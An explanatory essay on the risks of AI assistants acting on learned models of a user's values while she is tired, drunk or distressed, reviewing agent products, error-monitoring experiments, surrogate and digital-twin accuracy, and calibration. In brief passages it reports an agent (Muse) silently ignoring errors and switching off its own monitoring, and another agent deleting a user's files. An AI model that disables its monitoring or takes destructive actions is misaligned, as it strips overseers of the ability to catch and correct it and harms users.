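# Acting on a learned model of a person's values while the person is temporarily less able to catch its mistakes

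## What is a learned value model, and how does it depend on the person's corrections?

A value model is a learned estimate of what a particular person wants and how much each outcome matters to her. An AI assistant that acts for her needs this estimate because nobody spells out every wish in advance. The assistant fills the gaps from whatever it has on record, such as her past choices, complaints and passing remarks. Some of the estimate will be wrong, and the usual remedy is for her to notice the mistake and stop it.

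Correction is less reliable when the person has been up all night, or is drunk, grieving or running a high fever. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, relies heavily on human correction. Medicine, finance and transport have long had rules about people who are temporarily less capable. Both subjects apply to an assistant with real authority over someone's affairs, because its estimate of their values may be as wrong as ever when they are least likely to notice.

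In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) defined such assistants as agents with natural language interfaces that plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, "in line with the user's expectations". They also warned that as assistants gain autonomy, accidents from misread instructions become more likely.

Suppose a woman's assistant can read and send her mail and has access to her savings. She gets a job offer from abroad. From her past behaviour, the assistant is confident that she values decisiveness and would therefore want to accept the offer and break her lease. On an ordinary day she would read the draft acceptance and, if it was wrong, say so within ten seconds, but she has been awake for 22 hours after a family emergency and might not do so tonight.

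### What assistants can already do

Most of this access existed by December 2026. OpenAI launched its personal agents, dots, in September, and they are now available worldwide on the Plus subscription, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. They connect to more than 4,000 apps and work around the clock. A dot without an assigned task can only read, not send messages or change anything in an app, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. Otherwise, users set rules for when a dot acts alone and when it must ask, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users*.

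Meta released its agent, Muse, in the United States on September 8. It can access a person's email, calendar, payments, health apps and smart home, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*. It keeps working after the person closes the app. Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that the agent will check with the person before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase.

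Google's version is Tasks in Gemini, called Gemini Spark until October. Woodward (2026), in *Put Gemini to work for you*, announced in November that it had become free in six countries. Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses*, reported that it can phone businesses, schedule appointments and make purchases. According to Google's help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, which predates the name change, the agent can also cancel calendar events, reply to and forward mail, and delete files. It can run up to 15 tasks at once.

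Google's assistants can do less with money than with email. Gemini can read a linked bank account but cannot transfer, manage or invest the money in it, according to WAM's *Google links Gemini to Wallet for spending analysis, budgeting* (2026). Google's browser agent may also hand control back to the user for the last step of a payment or for accepting terms of service, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. So the woman's assistant, which has access to her savings, can do more with money than Google allows its own assistants to do. This difference matters less than it seems, because two emails, one to her employer and one to her landlord, would do most of the damage without moving any money.

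Much of the protection in these products comes from confirmation prompts, so it depends on the user. Google calls the user's active supervision "the most important way to protect against risk" and holds the user responsible for what the browser agent does, including unexpected purchases. The Spark help page also advises users to be extra watchful during important tasks, on sites with sensitive access, and wherever a mistake could be a problem. That list covers only features of the task, not the state of the user.

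### Where the estimate comes from

A person's choices are the most obvious evidence of her values. The system compares what she chose with what she could have chosen, and raises the probability of the values that would make her choice sensible. If she takes the 7 a.m. train over a cheaper one at nine, the system raises the probability that she values time over money slightly.

A person gives a rating by marking one of two answers as better, and the developer trains a model to predict these ratings. Many of the ratings used to train a commercial assistant come from other people, and they shape how it behaves by default toward someone it has little data on. Instructions come from the woman herself and are explicit ("never book me a middle seat"), but they are short and cover very little of what she values.

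An assistant also keeps stored memories, which are notes from earlier conversations. Meta advertises that Muse can act on details a person mentioned only once. This is useful for a friend's nut allergy, but less useful for "I can't stand dithering", which the woman typed once, after a bad meeting. In its Japanese launch text, *dots のご紹介* (2026), OpenAI promises more broadly that the longer someone works with a dot, the more it learns about their preferences, their way of thinking and the quality of work they expect.

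Past corrections are probably the most informative evidence per item, because they show exactly where the model's estimate was wrong. However, they include only the errors the person caught.

In a research paper, a value model is a set of possible preferences with a probability on each, such as a 98% probability that the person wants to move abroad. A product built on a language model may contain no such set, only notes, a history, and a large network that turns them into a next action. An outsider then has to infer the system's confidence from its behaviour, mainly from how readily it goes ahead without asking. The formal version is still the clearest way to see what can go wrong.

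Researchers also disagree about the form such an estimate should take. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, object to the common practice of representing a person's well-being as a utility function, which puts a single number on each outcome. That practice assumes that every part of a life can be measured on one scale, and that trading any part for any other is not wrong in itself. The woman may not think living near her family can be measured against salary. London and Heidari's alternative includes a basic minimum in each of several separate spheres of life. Their objection to utility functions seems fair, and an assistant that refused to trade away her home for a better salary would do less harm tonight. But the system would still have to learn which spheres matter to her and how, and it could get that wrong too.

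### Wrong, confident and misspecified

A value model is wrong when it differs from what the person actually wants, and confident when it puts a high probability on one answer. It can be wrong without being confident. Suppose she would not want a job she has been offered. An assistant that puts 55% on "accept" is leaning the wrong way, but it is uncertain enough to have good reason to ask her. An assistant that puts 98% on "accept" is confidently wrong and has almost no reason to ask. This is dangerous because the assistant uses the mistaken probability to decide whether to check with her.

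High confidence can be justified. An assistant is well calibrated if it is right in 98 of every 100 cases where it gives its answer a 98% chance of being correct, but it is still confidently wrong in the other two. Over enough decisions, some of those errors will matter. Researchers have to measure how often real models are wrong and how confident they are when that happens.

A different problem is misspecification, which means that the set of answers a model can give leaves out the true one. An invented example shows why this is serious. Suppose the assistant allows for two kinds of person. A decisive person makes any given choice quickly with probability 0.8, and a cautious person does so with probability 0.4. The assistant starts with even odds and then records ten quick choices, all about restaurants, trains and birthday presents. Each one doubles the odds in favour of "decisive", since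 0.8 is twice 0.4. After ten choices the odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%.

Now suppose that the woman is quick about small things but slow about where she lives. The set never included that kind of person, so more examples of restaurants and trains will push the number closer to 100% without making it more accurate.

Suppose we add the missing possibility, a person who is quick with probability 0.8 on small matters only, and give all three possibilities equal starting probability. The same ten choices now fit "decisive about everything" and "decisive about small things" equally well, so each ends up just under 50%. The assistant is now rightly very unsure about the lease and has good reason to ask.

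One correction does little to repair the two-person version. If she hesitates over the lease and the assistant counts this as a single slow choice, the odds that she is decisive fall by a factor of three (0.2 against 0.6), from 1,024 to 1 to about 341 to 1. The assistant is still 99.7% sure. A sensible designer would give an explicit "no" far more weight than that. Still, when the model is misspecified, much of a correction's value is in stopping the current action, and it may not improve the next one.

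(Gabriel and colleagues' report also speaks of "misspecified" instructions. Those are badly stated orders, which is a separate problem: a person can give a perfectly clear order to an assistant whose model of her is misspecified.)

### What it takes to correct an assistant

To correct an action, the person must notice that it goes against her values and stop, change or reverse it in time.

She has to notice a mistake, which means some sign of it must reach her and she must take it in. This is harder when the agent runs in the background. The Straits Times reported that one Meta employee who tested Muse before its launch found that it silently ignored some errors and at times switched off its own monitoring. A confirmation prompt helps a great deal because it puts the action on her screen, but after 22 hours awake she may read only the first line or swipe it away with her other notifications.

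She has to judge the action by comparing it with her settled preferences, the ones she holds to when well and reflective. For a job abroad, that means keeping the salary, the lease, and the family member now in hospital in mind at once. The assistant learned her style from her own mail, so its draft acceptance will sound like her even if it is mistaken. And her momentary preference, what she wants in her present state, may simply be to have one fewer thing to deal with.

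She has to intervene in time, and agents are fast. She needs to know where the stop button is, press it, and perhaps write to a landlord before he relists the flat. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, posted about an agent called OpenClaw deleting files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. Google tells users of its own agent to undo an action by following a link and making the changes themselves in the app concerned, which works for a calendar entry but can't unsend a letter of acceptance.

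Because the steps come in a row, small losses multiply. Suppose she manages each of the three steps nine times in ten, given that she managed the one before. She then corrects 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of the assistant's mistakes, and 27% get through. If her success rate at each step falls to seven in ten, she corrects only 34%. The share that gets through rises from about a quarter to about two thirds, even though the assistant is no worse than before. The rates multiply whatever their values, but these figures are made up, and experiments have to settle whether sleep loss, distress or drink lowers people's success at each step that much.

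A missed correction can also do harm later, because many systems learn from approvals as well as objections. If the woman taps "yes" at hour 22 because she wants the phone to go quiet, the assistant may treat the tap as evidence that she does want to move abroad, or that she likes it to handle big decisions with little discussion. The tap would then increase the value model's confidence.

### Impaired, incapacitated or simply away

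A temporary impairment is a passing state in which a person notices or corrects fewer errors than she usually does. Examples include sleep loss, acute distress, intoxication and delirium (sudden confusion that illness or drugs can cause). A night nurse who catches errors as well at 4 a.m. as at noon is not impaired in this sense.

Lasting incapacity, as in advanced dementia, is different because there is no recovery to wait for. Someone else has to decide, and families and courts have ways of appointing that person. The woman with the job offer doesn't need a guardian, because she can answer for herself after about nine hours of sleep. The two can overlap, since delirium often affects people who already have dementia, but in most cases of temporary incapacity, the decision can wait because the person is expected to recover within hours or days.

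Absence is the easier one to confuse with impairment, because if she is asleep or offline she corrects nothing, which looks like extreme impairment. Google warns that when a scheduled task runs while the user is offline, she may be unable to stop an unintended action. But absence is easy to recognise. An assistant that needs her confirmation does not get one, so the letter stays in the drafts folder, and no competent designer would count a sleeping person's silence as a yes. An impaired person is present and still replies, so the software receives the same tap on "approve" at hour 22 as at hour two.

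An assistant could try to estimate her condition from other signs. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper without experiments, Ferreira (2026) treats this estimate as part of what a good personal agent does, and adds that the agent never observes the person's condition directly.

Ferreira's paper lists the things an agent might do as "act, ask, monitor, defer or deliberately refrain", where "defer" means to put something off. Alignment researchers often use "defer to a person" to mean letting her decision stand in place of the system's own estimate. If the woman taps "yes, send it" at hour 22, deferring to her means sending the letter now, while deferring the decision means holding the letter back. From here on, "defer to the person" means only letting her decision stand, and "postpone" means leaving a decision until she has recovered.

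## Do fatigue, distress and intoxication weaken the ability to catch errors?

In the laboratory, fatigue, sleep loss and alcohol often make people worse at catching their own slips, though the size of the effect varies a lot and several experiments found none. The same may not be true of catching a machine's mistakes. In the experiment closest to supervising an assistant, people who had been awake for more than 20 hours followed a wrong recommendation much less often than rested people did.

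Both results matter for the woman with the job offer, who has been awake for 22 hours. The experiments don't show that tired people approve whatever they see, so they don't justify an assistant treating her "yes" at that hour as worthless.

### Two hours of the same task

*Mental Fatigue, Motivation and Action Monitoring* (Boksem, Meijman and Lorist, 2005) reports an experiment in which nineteen healthy people aged 18 to 26 did a task for two hours without a break. They had handed in their watches and did not know when it would end. A screen showed either an H, which called for a response with the left hand, or an S, which called for the right. The letter could appear on either side of the screen, and an H on the right tempts people to use the wrong hand. After each response, participants had half a second to correct themselves.

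In the first 20 minutes they got 9.2% of responses wrong and immediately corrected 73% of those errors. In the last 20 minutes of the two hours they got 12.9% wrong and corrected 39%. Multiplying these figures gives about 2.5 uncorrected errors per 100 responses at the start and 7.9 at the end. Uncorrected errors therefore tripled, while total errors rose by two fifths.

The participants also stopped slowing down after their errors. Rested people usually respond slightly more slowly after an error, which psychologists call post-error slowing and often interpret as caution. *Errors and Action Monitoring* (Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq, 2020), a review of how people handle their own errors, attributes part of the slowing to surprise, which briefly makes people worse at taking in what comes next. Accuracy after an error does not always improve, and sometimes it falls. Losing the slowing therefore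 suggests that errors no longer register in the usual way, but it doesn't prove that the person has become careless.

After two hours, participants saw a message that the researchers would now compare them with one another and pay the best performers 25 euros. Their average response time fell from 485 to 463 milliseconds, close to the 457 they had started with. The error rate barely changed, from 12.9% to 12.7%. Post-error slowing returned, but only to about a third of its original size by Vidal and colleagues' reading. Tired participants could still make an effort, but they had to put it into either speed or accuracy, and none improved on both. About half got faster and made more errors, while the others became more accurate. The researchers grouped people by how their performance had changed, so the contrast between the groups is partly built in.

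Fatigue does not always cause a drop like the one to 39%. *Mental Fatigue* had no comparison group that rested for two hours, so boredom may explain some of the drop. A companion experiment in Boksem's doctoral thesis, *Impaired Control and Reduced ACC Activity During Mental Fatigue*, found no drop. Fifteen young women did a similar task for two hours, with distracting letters on either side of the target, and had the same half second to correct themselves. After the first half hour they no longer slowed down following an error, but they corrected about 78% of their errors throughout.

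The researchers suggested that such a quick correction may not require the person to detect an error. She presses too early, her brain keeps processing the letter, and the right response follows the wrong one. This is plausible, but it makes the other experiment harder to understand, because the corrections that fell to 39% were also quick ones.

Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2015) used a comparison group in *Sustained Attention is Associated with Error Processing Impairment*. Of 41 men, 20 first spent an hour pressing a key whenever a number appeared. All 41 then sorted pictures with four keys. The tired men made errors 5% of the time, against 3% for the others. After an error, they slowed down by 340 milliseconds, against 403 for the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that fatigue does no harm, because the men made so few errors. The researchers dropped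 eight men for making fewer than five, and other exclusions left 15 in each group.

### Two brain signals

All three experiments also recorded brain activity through scalp electrodes, and these results agree better. Within about a tenth of a second of a wrong response, the electrodes pick up a brief negative voltage near the top of the head, called the error-related negativity (ERN). In *Mental Fatigue*, the ERN shrank from 9.5 to 3.5 microvolts over the two hours. It also shrank in the companion experiment, and it was smaller in Xiao's tired group than in the rested one.

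The ERN starts before the finger has finished pressing the button. Vidal and colleagues describe a patient who could no longer feel how her limbs were moving but still produced a large ERN. So the brain can react to a mistake without seeing or feeling its result, apparently by comparing the command it sent to the muscles with the one it should have sent. A smaller version of the signal follows correct responses, which suggests that the brain makes this comparison all the time.

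People often stop an error before anyone can see it. Electrodes on the thumb muscles show that the wrong thumb sometimes twitches without pressing its button, and then the correct thumb responds. Researchers call this a partial error. The share of wrong starts that a person stops in time measures how well she monitors herself. In one experiment that Vidal and colleagues cite, healthy adults who had not lost sleep stopped 93% of wrong starts when they tried to be accurate and 71% when they tried to be fast.

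But a person can produce an ERN without knowing that she has made a mistake. Awareness is associated with a later signal, the error positivity (Pe), a positive voltage roughly 200 to 400 milliseconds after the error. Awareness matters more for someone supervising an assistant, because she won't hold back the letter if she doesn't notice the mistake.

### A night without sleep

Chmiel and Nadobnik (2026), in *Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1*, reviewed 82 studies of how sleep loss changes such signals. They found strong evidence that sleep loss impairs people's ability to monitor their own performance. The ERN was often smaller, while results for the Pe were more variable. The studies' methods differed too much to calculate an average effect. Eight of the experiments in the review show how mixed the results are.

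| Participants | Sleep loss | ERN (early error signal) | Pe (awareness signal) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 adults | about 25.5 hours awake | smaller | smaller | more errors; no adjustment after them |
| 16 students | one night | smaller | no clear change | fewer immediate corrections, but only on trials with misleading cues |
| 24 students, half with incentives | one night | smaller only without incentives | smaller | less accurate; weaker adjustment after errors |
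| 12 adults | 26 hours awake | smaller | not reported | more errors on trials with misleading cues |
| 17 women | about 20 hours awake | no change | smaller | no more errors than when alert; less slowing after them |
| 14 adults | about 27 hours awake | no change | no change | noticed their errors as often as when rested |
| 27 adults | three nights with 3 hours in bed | no change | smaller | noticed fewer errors, and more slowly |
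| 33 students | 24 and 36 hours awake | no change | smaller at 24 hours, normal at 36 | noticed fewest errors at 24 hours |

The ERN shrank in four of the eight studies and held steady in the other four, so "strong evidence" seems too strong for that signal. The Pe shrank in five of the seven studies that reported it, which is more worrying for a tired person's ability to catch mistakes.

In the last three experiments in the table, participants also reported whether they had made an error, which is a better measure than any voltage. One night without sleep made no difference to the 14 adults, but three nights of little sleep did harm in another experiment. The 33 students did worst after 24 hours without sleep and had improved by 36 hours. The researchers thought the students were compensating. Time of day may also have helped, since tests 12 hours apart fall at opposite points of the body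 clock.

An assistant that judged impairment only by hours since the person last slept would wrongly rate the students as worse at 36 hours than at 24, and it might miss someone who had been sleeping only three hours a night.

The 17 women who had been awake for about 20 hours come nearest to the woman with the job offer. They made no more errors than when alert, so an observer who counted mistakes would have seen nothing wrong. They slowed down less after their errors, and their awareness signal was weaker. (They also rated their own performance as worse, though whether people can judge their own impairment is a separate matter.)

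Incentives gave only partial protection. The sleepless students who could earn a reward kept a normal ERN and were more accurate than those who could not, but most of the effects of sleep loss remained. In *Mental Fatigue*, where participants were offered money only after two hours of work, any recovery in the ERN was too small to be statistically significant.

Most of these samples are small, and Chmiel and Nadobnik note that the field relies on healthy young adults, often with strict limits on medication, sleep habits and medical history. This selection makes the experiments cleaner but excludes many of the people for whom temporary impairment would matter most, such as a 70-year-old with a fever.

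### When the right answer changes

None of these tasks involved a right answer that later became wrong. In the woman's case, accepting the job might have been the right decision until the family emergency, and to catch the assistant's mistake she has to notice that it no longer is.

Whitney, Hinson and colleagues at Washington State University ran an experiment with this kind of change, described in the university's *Breakthrough study links sleep loss, decision disasters*. Twenty-six healthy adults spent six days in a laboratory, and half of them stayed awake for 62 hours. Participants saw a series of numbers and had less than a second to respond to each or hold back. They could learn which numbers were worth responding to only by winning or losing pretend money. Once both groups had begun to learn, the researchers swapped the numbers worth responding to with the others, without telling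 anyone.

Rested people worked out the change within 8 to 16 numbers. The sleepless group had almost no success even after 40.

The sleep-deprived group learnt the first rule from the same feedback as the others, but could not give it up once it stopped working. Van Dongen, one of the researchers, therefore went too far in concluding that a sleep-deprived person's brain "simply can't process feedback". For supervising an assistant, difficulty giving up an old rule is arguably worse than a general inability to process feedback, because routine approvals would look fine all night and the failure would come on the one decision where circumstances had changed.

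Still, 62 hours is almost three times as long as the woman has been awake, and the experiment does not show how much of the effect appears by hour 22. Longer sleep loss does not always produce such a collapse either. In an experiment that Chmiel and Nadobnik include, 11 male students played a gambling game after 72 hours awake. Their brains responded less to wins and losses, but their scores did not reliably fall. With so few players, the experiment could easily have missed a real decline.

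### Alcohol

Alcohol seems to weaken the ability to catch errors at lower doses than it takes to impair ordinary performance. Vidal and colleagues describe an experiment by Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2002) in which people responded to one feature of a display while another feature suggested the wrong response. At low doses, the drinkers were as accurate as people who had taken a placebo. The lowest dose slowed them by only 8 milliseconds, from 352 to 360.

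However, their ERN was smaller, and they did not make one of the adjustments that sober people usually make after an error, which is to pay less attention to the misleading feature on the next trial. Their brain responses to the display itself were normal, so alcohol had not simply dampened all electrical activity in the brain.

Someone who has had a glass or two may work at her usual standard but react less to her own mistakes. That doesn't mean she corrects fewer of them. In the companion experiment on fatigue, the ERN, a brain signal that follows errors, shrank over two hours, but the rate of immediate correction did not change. A weaker signal is reason to suspect that drinkers miss more errors, but the evidence would be much stronger if it included a count of the errors they missed.

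A sleepless night and being over the drink-drive limit can affect the brain differently, although Chmiel and Nadobnik accept safety campaigns' comparison of the two for overall performance. In a study of 54 men that they review, 30 hours without sleep delayed an early visual response in the brain, while a blood alcohol level of around 0.08% delayed a later response that researchers associate with control over responses. There is no reason to expect two drinks to equal a fixed number of hours awake, at least for catching errors.

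### Checking a machine at four in the morning

Everything so far concerns people's own mistakes, mostly made in a fraction of a second. An assistant's user must instead decide whether to trust a machine's proposal. The concern here is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when it is wrong. Sleepy people might be especially prone to it, because checking a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it.

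A Berlin experiment from 2011 found the opposite. Thirty-two engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system that kept oxygen, pressure and other values within limits. When something broke, an automated aid named the cause. For half of the students, it also carried out the repair once they confirmed it. All of the students could check each diagnosis by clicking on the relevant readings. The researchers had told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check it.

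Each student worked one session during the day and another from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave only one wrong diagnosis, late in the second session, which was the daytime session for half the students and the night session for the others.

Seven of the 16 students who were given the wrong diagnosis during the day followed it, compared with one of 16 at night. Students had also checked more thoroughly at night throughout, opening 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% by day, and taking 22.7 seconds before ordering a repair instead of 19.6. The daytime mistakes came from incomplete checking. The seven who followed the aid had opened about 62% of the readings that would have exposed its error, while the other nine had opened all of them.

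The extra care had drawbacks. At night, the students became slower as the session went on at a second task, clicking on an icon whenever it appeared, and they reported more effort. When the researchers took the aid away at the end of the night, the students who had relied on it to carry out the repairs had more trouble managing faults by hand than they had during the day.

This is only one experiment, and its main result rests on a single decision by each of 32 people. The students were also not badly impaired, averaging 309 milliseconds at night and 293 by day in a test of simple reactions. But it is a serious counterexample, because it tested almost exactly the question at issue and the difference between seven and one is large.

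Other evidence suggests that tired people can still make important judgements well. In a study that Chmiel and Nadobnik summarise, 56 novice drivers looked for hazards in pictures of traffic, half of them after a night without sleep. The sleepless drivers were not generally slower, and they were more accurate at spotting hidden hazards. Sixteen doctors who had slept about four hours while on call kept most of their accuracy on an attention test, although they felt sleepier and remembered less.

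### How both findings can be true

Most likely, tired people can make less effort but still have some choice about where to direct it. The Berlin students knew they were sleepy, had been told to check, and regarded finding the fault as their main job. They put their effort into that and left the icon for later. The tired participants in *Mental Fatigue* did something similar when money was at stake, since each improved in either speed or accuracy but not both.

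The tasks also differ in how much time they allow for checking. A student with 20 seconds and a list of readings can make up for slower thinking by looking twice, but a participant with half a second to correct a wrong press doesn't have time to do that. The sleep-deprived volunteers in Washington couldn't do it either, because they had less than a second for each number and nothing to look up.

The tired woman is therefore more likely to miss a mistake than the Berlin result might suggest. Her main task tonight is her family, and the assistant's confirmation prompt is like the icon in the corner of the screen, which people attended to less as the night went on. She might well read the draft more carefully than usual if she had set aside ten minutes for the job offer, but there is little reason to expect that if the prompt arrives while she is on the phone to the hospital.

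The prompt would also have to give her something to check. The Berlin aid named a specific fault, which users could check against the readings. A well-written acceptance letter gives her no similar way to tell whether she should send it. The salary, the start date, the new manager's name and everything else in it may be accurate, and sending it may still be a mistake.

### From a button to a letter

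Vidal and colleagues warn against drawing advice about real workplaces directly from these tasks, but they think the tasks can still show what to avoid. Laboratories are quiet and simple, with nothing else to attend to, so if a person's monitoring fails there, it will probably fail in a noisy kitchen too.

That argument is convincing for slips of the hand but less so for decisions, because the laboratory removes people's defences along with their distractions. Participants responding to a flashing H can't reread it, sleep on their answer, or ask a brother for his opinion. Real life may be harder on a tired person than the laboratory in some ways and easier in others, and the Berlin students show how much an extra 20 seconds can help.

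Researchers have found the ERN or similar signals outside button-pressing tasks, for example when people misname a picture, miss the ball in a baseball video game, or drive on a real road. Those are still the person's own actions. When an assistant drafts a letter, the woman has sent no command to her muscles that her brain could compare with the right one. A related signal follows outside information about a mistake, and researchers generally assume that it shares some of its sources in the brain with the ERN. The response to wins and losses that weakened after 72 hours awake was a signal of this kind, but it is only indirect evidence about how well a tired person catches mistakes when reading an email.

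A bigger gap is that none of these experiments measured whether fatigue makes people worse at recognizing their own settled preferences, which is the part of correction that matters most for a value model. In every experiment, the researchers had fixed the right answer beforehand, such as that an H meant the left hand or that a valve was leaking. The woman has to judge the letter by her own settled preferences, and at hour 22 she might read every line correctly and still misjudge what she prefers.

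None of them put people in acute distress and counted the errors they missed, either. One experiment in Chmiel and Nadobnik's review is indirectly relevant. Fifty-one young adults looked at upsetting pictures and tried to calm themselves, either by thinking about something else or by reinterpreting the picture. Both methods reduced the brain's emotional response in rested people but not in people who had missed a night's sleep, although the sleep-deprived people still felt that the methods had helped. So the woman may be more upset tonight because she is tired. Experiments on fatigue can't show how much being upset would itself lower her chance of catching the assistant's mistake.

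A person who catches a mistake still needs a way to correct it. Vidal and colleagues open their review with a railway accident near Flaujac, France, in August 1985. A traffic controller sent a train onto a single-track line while a late train was still coming the other way. He realised his error almost immediately, so by the standards of these experiments he was excellent at catching errors. But he had no radio link to the driver, and 35 people died in the collision. The woman will be in much the same position if she sees what is wrong with the letter only after the assistant has sent it.

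## How often is a learned model of a person confidently wrong?

Weaker checking does harm only when there is a mistake to catch, so the woman's risk tonight also depends on how often her assistant is wrong about her. In recent tests, models of individual people correctly predicted between just under 60% and almost 87% of their choices, so an assistant relying on such a model would often be wrong. It is harder to say how often it would be confidently wrong, because accuracy figures don't measure how confident a model was in its errors.

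### How well relatives do

Doctors face this problem when a patient can't make decisions. They ask a surrogate, often a spouse or an adult child, what the patient would choose. Surrogates answer correctly about 68% of the time.

That figure comes from a review of 16 studies. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes their method. Researchers gave patients hypothetical scenarios, such as a coma after a major stroke, and asked whether they would want a ventilator, resuscitation or some other treatment. Each surrogate then predicted the patient's answers without seeing them. The studies covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers. More than 90% of the 151 scenarios involved treatment the patient would need to stay alive.

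The "right answer" was therefore what a patient said about an imagined illness while well enough to fill in a questionnaire. Nobody can find out what patients want while they are incapacitated, so nobody can measure how accurate surrogates are when they actually have to decide for them.

Accuracy also varies widely around the average. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median accuracy of 71% across studies whose scenarios involve cognitive impairment. In one of them, a 1997 study of 60 pairs, accuracy ranged from 17% to 97% depending on the scenario. Conversation seems to help. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had already discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate, although families who talk about death may also know each other better in other ways.

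*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. That is too harsh if chance means a coin toss between yes and no, but a coin toss is a low standard. If 75% of patients would refuse a certain treatment, someone who answers "refuse" for everybody will be right 75% of the time without knowing anything about the individual patients. A model of a particular person has to be right more often than that before its accuracy shows that it has learned something about her.

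### Machines that predict treatment choices

Ethicists have long proposed replacing or supplementing a relative's guess with a preference predictor, a model that estimates which treatment an incapacitated patient would choose. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) presented the first proof of concept that uses machine learning. The researchers tried several techniques on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, a sample chosen to represent the population.

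Survey answers are again the standard of correctness, and they can be a poor one. Swiss participants in that survey also imagined having a cardiac arrest and said whether they would want to be resuscitated. Separately, they estimated how likely a 70-year-old resuscitated outside a hospital is to survive and be discharged. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* found that people who overestimated the odds were more likely to want the treatment. Some of them might refuse it if they knew the real odds, but a predictor trained on their answers would still be scored as correct for saying they want it.

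*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) proposed P4, a language model trained on the patient's own material, such as her earlier treatment decisions. This was partly a response to the ethical objection that decisions about a patient shouldn't be based on other people's wishes. A group in Singapore is now building a P4 that uses structured scenarios to learn a person's priorities, such as how she weighs a longer life against independence, and applies them to new cases. Participants agreed with an early prototype 86.7% of the time, according to NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*.

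This is well above the surrogates' 68%, but the two figures may not be comparable. NUS Medicine doesn't say how many people took part, or whether they answered before seeing the system's suggestion. People who see a sensible suggestion first may go along with it, which would make the system seem better at predicting their answers than it is.

### Imitating a particular person

Outside medicine, researchers test much the same ability with digital twins, which are usually language models that read a long record of one person's answers and then try to answer new questions as that person would. The largest such test set, Twin-2K-500, covers more than 2,000 people. According to *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), it supplies 500 of each person's answers as input and holds back 88 for the model to predict. Forty of the 88 held-back questions ask whether the person would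 buy a product at a given price, which is close to what a shopping assistant has to guess.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the basic twins reached an average accuracy of 71.7%. That is about 87.7% of the score people achieved when they answered the same questions again, which means the people matched their own earlier answers only about 82% of the time. Park and colleagues (2024) found a similar ratio with a different set of people. Their models, built from interviews and surveys, reproduced participants' answers to an American social survey 86% as consistently as the participants did themselves, which does not mean that 86% of the models' answers were correct.

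A person's own consistency is a useful yardstick, but it isn't a strict upper limit. Suppose someone has a usual answer to each yes/no question and gives it nine times in ten. She will give the same answer twice in a row with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A model that knew her usual answers would predict her correctly 90% of the time, and so would beat her own consistency. It would still have no business being 98% sure across the board. (If she is rock solid on some questions and wavers on others, 98% may be reasonable for the solid ones, provided the model can tell which they are.)

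*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review that found most patients' end-of-life treatment preferences are stable, but about 30% of patients change theirs in ways that are hard to predict.

Accuracy can also be much lower than 71.7%. In one consumer-choice experiment in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins correctly predicted less than 60% of individual choices. The same experiment tested the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse version of one option makes people more likely to choose the better version. The human participants showed the effect but their twins did not, which made the twins' choices more rational in this respect but less accurate as predictions.

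That scoring is odd for an assistant, because tests of this kind measure whether a model predicts what people do, and a model can predict better by learning their errors. If the woman picks the more expensive phone because the shop has placed a bad one next to it, she may not want an assistant that copies the mistake.

### Reading about someone and learning from her

Commercial assistants mostly learn about a user by reading notes on her. Two studies of moral choices suggest this may be a weak way to learn. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models predicted how individual people would choose between patients who need a kidney. Showing a model 20 of the person's earlier decisions led to little or no systematic improvement. The language models didn't use the information in those decisions, which was enough for a small neural network trained on them to get 82.4% right, or 76.1% when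 people could also say they were undecided.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) gave language models more information, including participants' written explanations of their choices. Among participants who wrote explanations, a simple weighted sum of features predicted 82.3% of choices, and the best language-model setup predicted 79.2%. That gap is small, and neither study's data resembles a year of someone's email. Transplant questions compare a few listed features, which suits a simple formula very well.

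Still, if an assistant reads ten facts about the woman and predicts what most people would do, its reply will sound personal because it mentions her sister and her lease. She would have trouble telling from the reply whether those facts had changed the prediction.

### How sure the model is

To check a model's calibration, researchers group its predictions by stated confidence, then compare each group's confidence with the share of predictions in that group that were correct.

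Three hypothetical assistants show why this matters separately from accuracy. Each makes 100 decisions for someone and picks the right option in 72, close to the twins' average. Each asks the person before acting unless it is at least 90% sure.

| Assistant | Confidence it states | Right | Questions it asks | Errors without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 72% on every decision | 72 | 100 | 0 |
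| Discerning | 95% on 40 decisions, 57% on 60 | 38 + 34 = 72 | 60 | 2 |
| Overconfident | 95% on every decision | 72 | 0 | 28 |

All three assistants would get the same score on a test that counted only right answers. The vague assistant is perfectly calibrated but almost useless, because it asks about everything. The discerning assistant is also calibrated, and it distinguishes easy decisions from hard ones. The overconfident assistant overstates its accuracy by 23 percentage points and makes 28 mistakes that the person had no chance to stop.

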